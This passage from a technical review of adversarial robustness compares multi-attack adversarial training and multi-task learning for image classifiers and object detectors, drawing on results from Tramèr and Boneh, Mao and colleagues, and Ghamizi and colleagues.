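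Maximum training uses only the most harmful version of each image, while average training uses all of them. Worse-of-two training follows the maximum strategy. Tramèr and Boneh's attacks have different budgets, so no attack limited to one of those budgets can produce every image the others can, and the containment argument doesn't apply. Zhang and Wang's two attacks share a budget, which removes the main reason for taking a maximum.

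One experiment on CIFAR-10 used two attacks. One had the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits the change to each pixel value, and the other had an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Correct under both attacks | Average over the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attack only | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| $\ell_1$ attack only | 53.1 | 60.0 |
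| Average of both | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Maximum of both | 61.1 | 64.1 |

Training on $\ell_1$ attacks gives 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives little protection against $\ell_1$ attacks. Training on both helps, but separate networks reach 71.0% and 66.2% against the attacks they were trained on, so a single network without any trade-off could classify 66.2% of images correctly under both. Maximum training beats average training by less than 2 points on 1,000 test images, which could be chance.

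Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some trade-offs are unavoidable, using an artificial task. Each example has one strong feature, which is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features that lean slightly towards the correct class. Suppose 10,000 weak features average +0.02 each, so their sum is about 200. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that shifts every feature by 0.04 can change that sum to about −200 but barely changes the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can only reduce the sum of the weak ones from 200 to 198. A classifier has to rely on one kind of feature or the other, and no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks.

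The proof depends on the two budgets having different shapes, so it gives no reason to expect such a trade-off between classification-loss and box-loss attacks, which can change the same pixels by the same amounts. It is more relevant to faint noise and patches, because noise changes every pixel slightly and a patch changes a few by a lot. Even there a trade-off isn't certain. *PBCAT* trained on both, and the score on clean images fell by only half a point.

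A network trained against individual attacks may still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh combined two attacks by rotating and shifting images by less than the limit and adding weaker noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the worse of the two full-strength attacks classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine them.

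Training on several attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. On handwritten digits, a network trained against three kinds of perturbation seemed robust when tested with gradient attacks, but was only 52% accurate under attacks that don't use gradients. It had learned to ignore small pixel values, so the gradient attacks had no gradient to follow.

A later method chooses between attacks at every step instead of at the end. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls it MSD and compares it with maximum and average training. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) explains that MSD builds a single perturbation by taking whichever kind of step raises the loss most. A detector version could follow either the classification gradient or the box gradient at each step. It would keep the two gradients separate,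 as Zhang and Wang wanted, but by mixing the two kinds of step it could still reach compromise images that their rule misses.

### Newer results with many attacks

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 21 attacks. Three were pixel attacks with different budgets, and most of the others imitated changes such as fog, blur or JPEG compression. They first took a network already robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, trained it briefly on one attack at a time, and measured the effect on the others. Training on pixel attacks improved robustness to most of the imitated changes, but training on most of those changes reduced robustness to pixel attacks. The total change in accuracy over all pairs of attacks was slightly negative.

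Mixing the attacks worked much better. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to between 51.2% and 52.1%, depending on the mixing rule. The rules included choosing attacks at random, cycling through them in a fixed order, averaging over all of them, and a new method that favours attacks whose training seems to help against the others. Most of the gain came from mixing the attacks at all, since the rules differed by less than one point. The rule mattered more on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy ranged from 53.0% to 57.8%. Averaging over all 21 attacks at every step took about 20 times as long as using one attack per step.

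These averages can hide a serious weakness. Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks has an average accuracy of 44.9% but classifies 16.4% of images correctly under both attacks. Papers don't agree on what to call the two measures. *S2O* (2026) uses "union accuracy" for the share of images that withstand every attack, which can't exceed the accuracy under the worst attack. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" for the average over two attacks.

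### Are networks with several tasks harder to attack?

If a network becomes more robust by learning several tasks, a detector might gain some protection just from having two. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that it does, because the gradients of different tasks partly cancel. They measured vulnerability by how much a small perturbation can raise the average loss over $M$ tasks. If the gradients are equally large on average and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, their theorem reduces to

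$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

Two unrelated tasks are then 0.71 times as vulnerable as one, and two tasks with a correlation of 0.5 are 0.87 times as vulnerable. But part of this reduction comes from averaging the losses. Detectors add their losses instead, and for unrelated tasks the possible rise in the sum grows with $\sqrt{M}$. The theorem also assumes an attack on all the tasks at once, so it doesn't cover attacks on a single task.

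Mao and colleagues tested that case. They trained 110 networks on indoor photographs, each on a pair of tasks from a set of 11, then attacked only the main task with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 4. The second task improved robustness in 90 of the 110 networks, and the average improvement was about 10%. A second task also helped in adversarial training on driving scenes. Under an attack aimed at the segmentation score, adding depth as the second task raised that score from 17.05 to 19.45.

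Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 networks and found the benefit unreliable. The benefit held under an $\ell_2$ budget, which the theorem assumes, but not consistently under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and not above a budget of 4. With larger backbones, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when one task was attacked. They concluded that the vulnerability of the added task matters more than the number of tasks. In several combinations, segmentation accounted for most of the increase in vulnerability.

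The difference in budget explains some of the disagreement, and the task weights may explain some too. Mao and colleagues gave the second task a weight of 0.1 or less in these experiments, while Ghamizi and colleagues first weighted all tasks equally. When Ghamizi and colleagues switched to weights tuned for accuracy, the networks looked much more robust. In a network that also learned segmentation, PGD increased the depth error by 5.7 times its clean value with equal weights, but by only 1.3 times with tuned weights. Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, increased the error by 17 times with equal weights and 18 times with tuned ones. The tuned weights had therefore made PGD less effective without making the network more robust, as happened with RobustDet.

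Adding tasks can still help if engineers choose them well. *GAT* (2023) adds tasks to adversarial training and reports 56.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, higher than eight other methods. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the benefits of multi-task learning as "quite well-explored". That is too generous, because those benefits often disappeared in the larger study.

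### How detectors differ

Mao and colleagues suggest that if an attack makes one task fail, a car can still rely on the other. That works for depth and segmentation, which give separate outputs. In a detector, classification and box regression describe the same candidate boxes, and a detection is correct only if both its label and its box are correct, so an attacker can spoil it by changing either one. If 80% of labels and 80% of boxes remain correct under attack, and the errors are independent, only 64% of detections are correct.

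Non-maximum suppression (NMS) adds a connection that the other networks don't have. Zhang and Wang remove NMS during training, so neither the classification loss nor the box-regression loss measures its effects. An attack can therefore remove more correct detections from one image than from another with the same total loss.

An attack on one of a detector's losses can cause several kinds of error, whereas an attack on a classifier can cause only a wrong label. A detector that resists attacks on one loss may therefore still be vulnerable to a particular kind of error. In Winter and colleagues' experiments, training on mislabeling attacks only partly protected detectors against the OSFD attack.

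Robustness to several attacks is also harder to measure for detectors than for classifiers. With a classifier, a researcher can count the images that it labels correctly under every attack. Tramèr and Boneh found that most images were labeled correctly under either all the attacks or none, so accuracy under the worst single attack was close to the share labeled correctly under all of them. Average precision has no such count because it is computed by ranking detections from the whole test set together. The lowest average precision in a table shows how a detector performs when the attacker uses the same attack on every image. An attacker who hid the pedestrians in one image and added false ones to the next could lower the score further.
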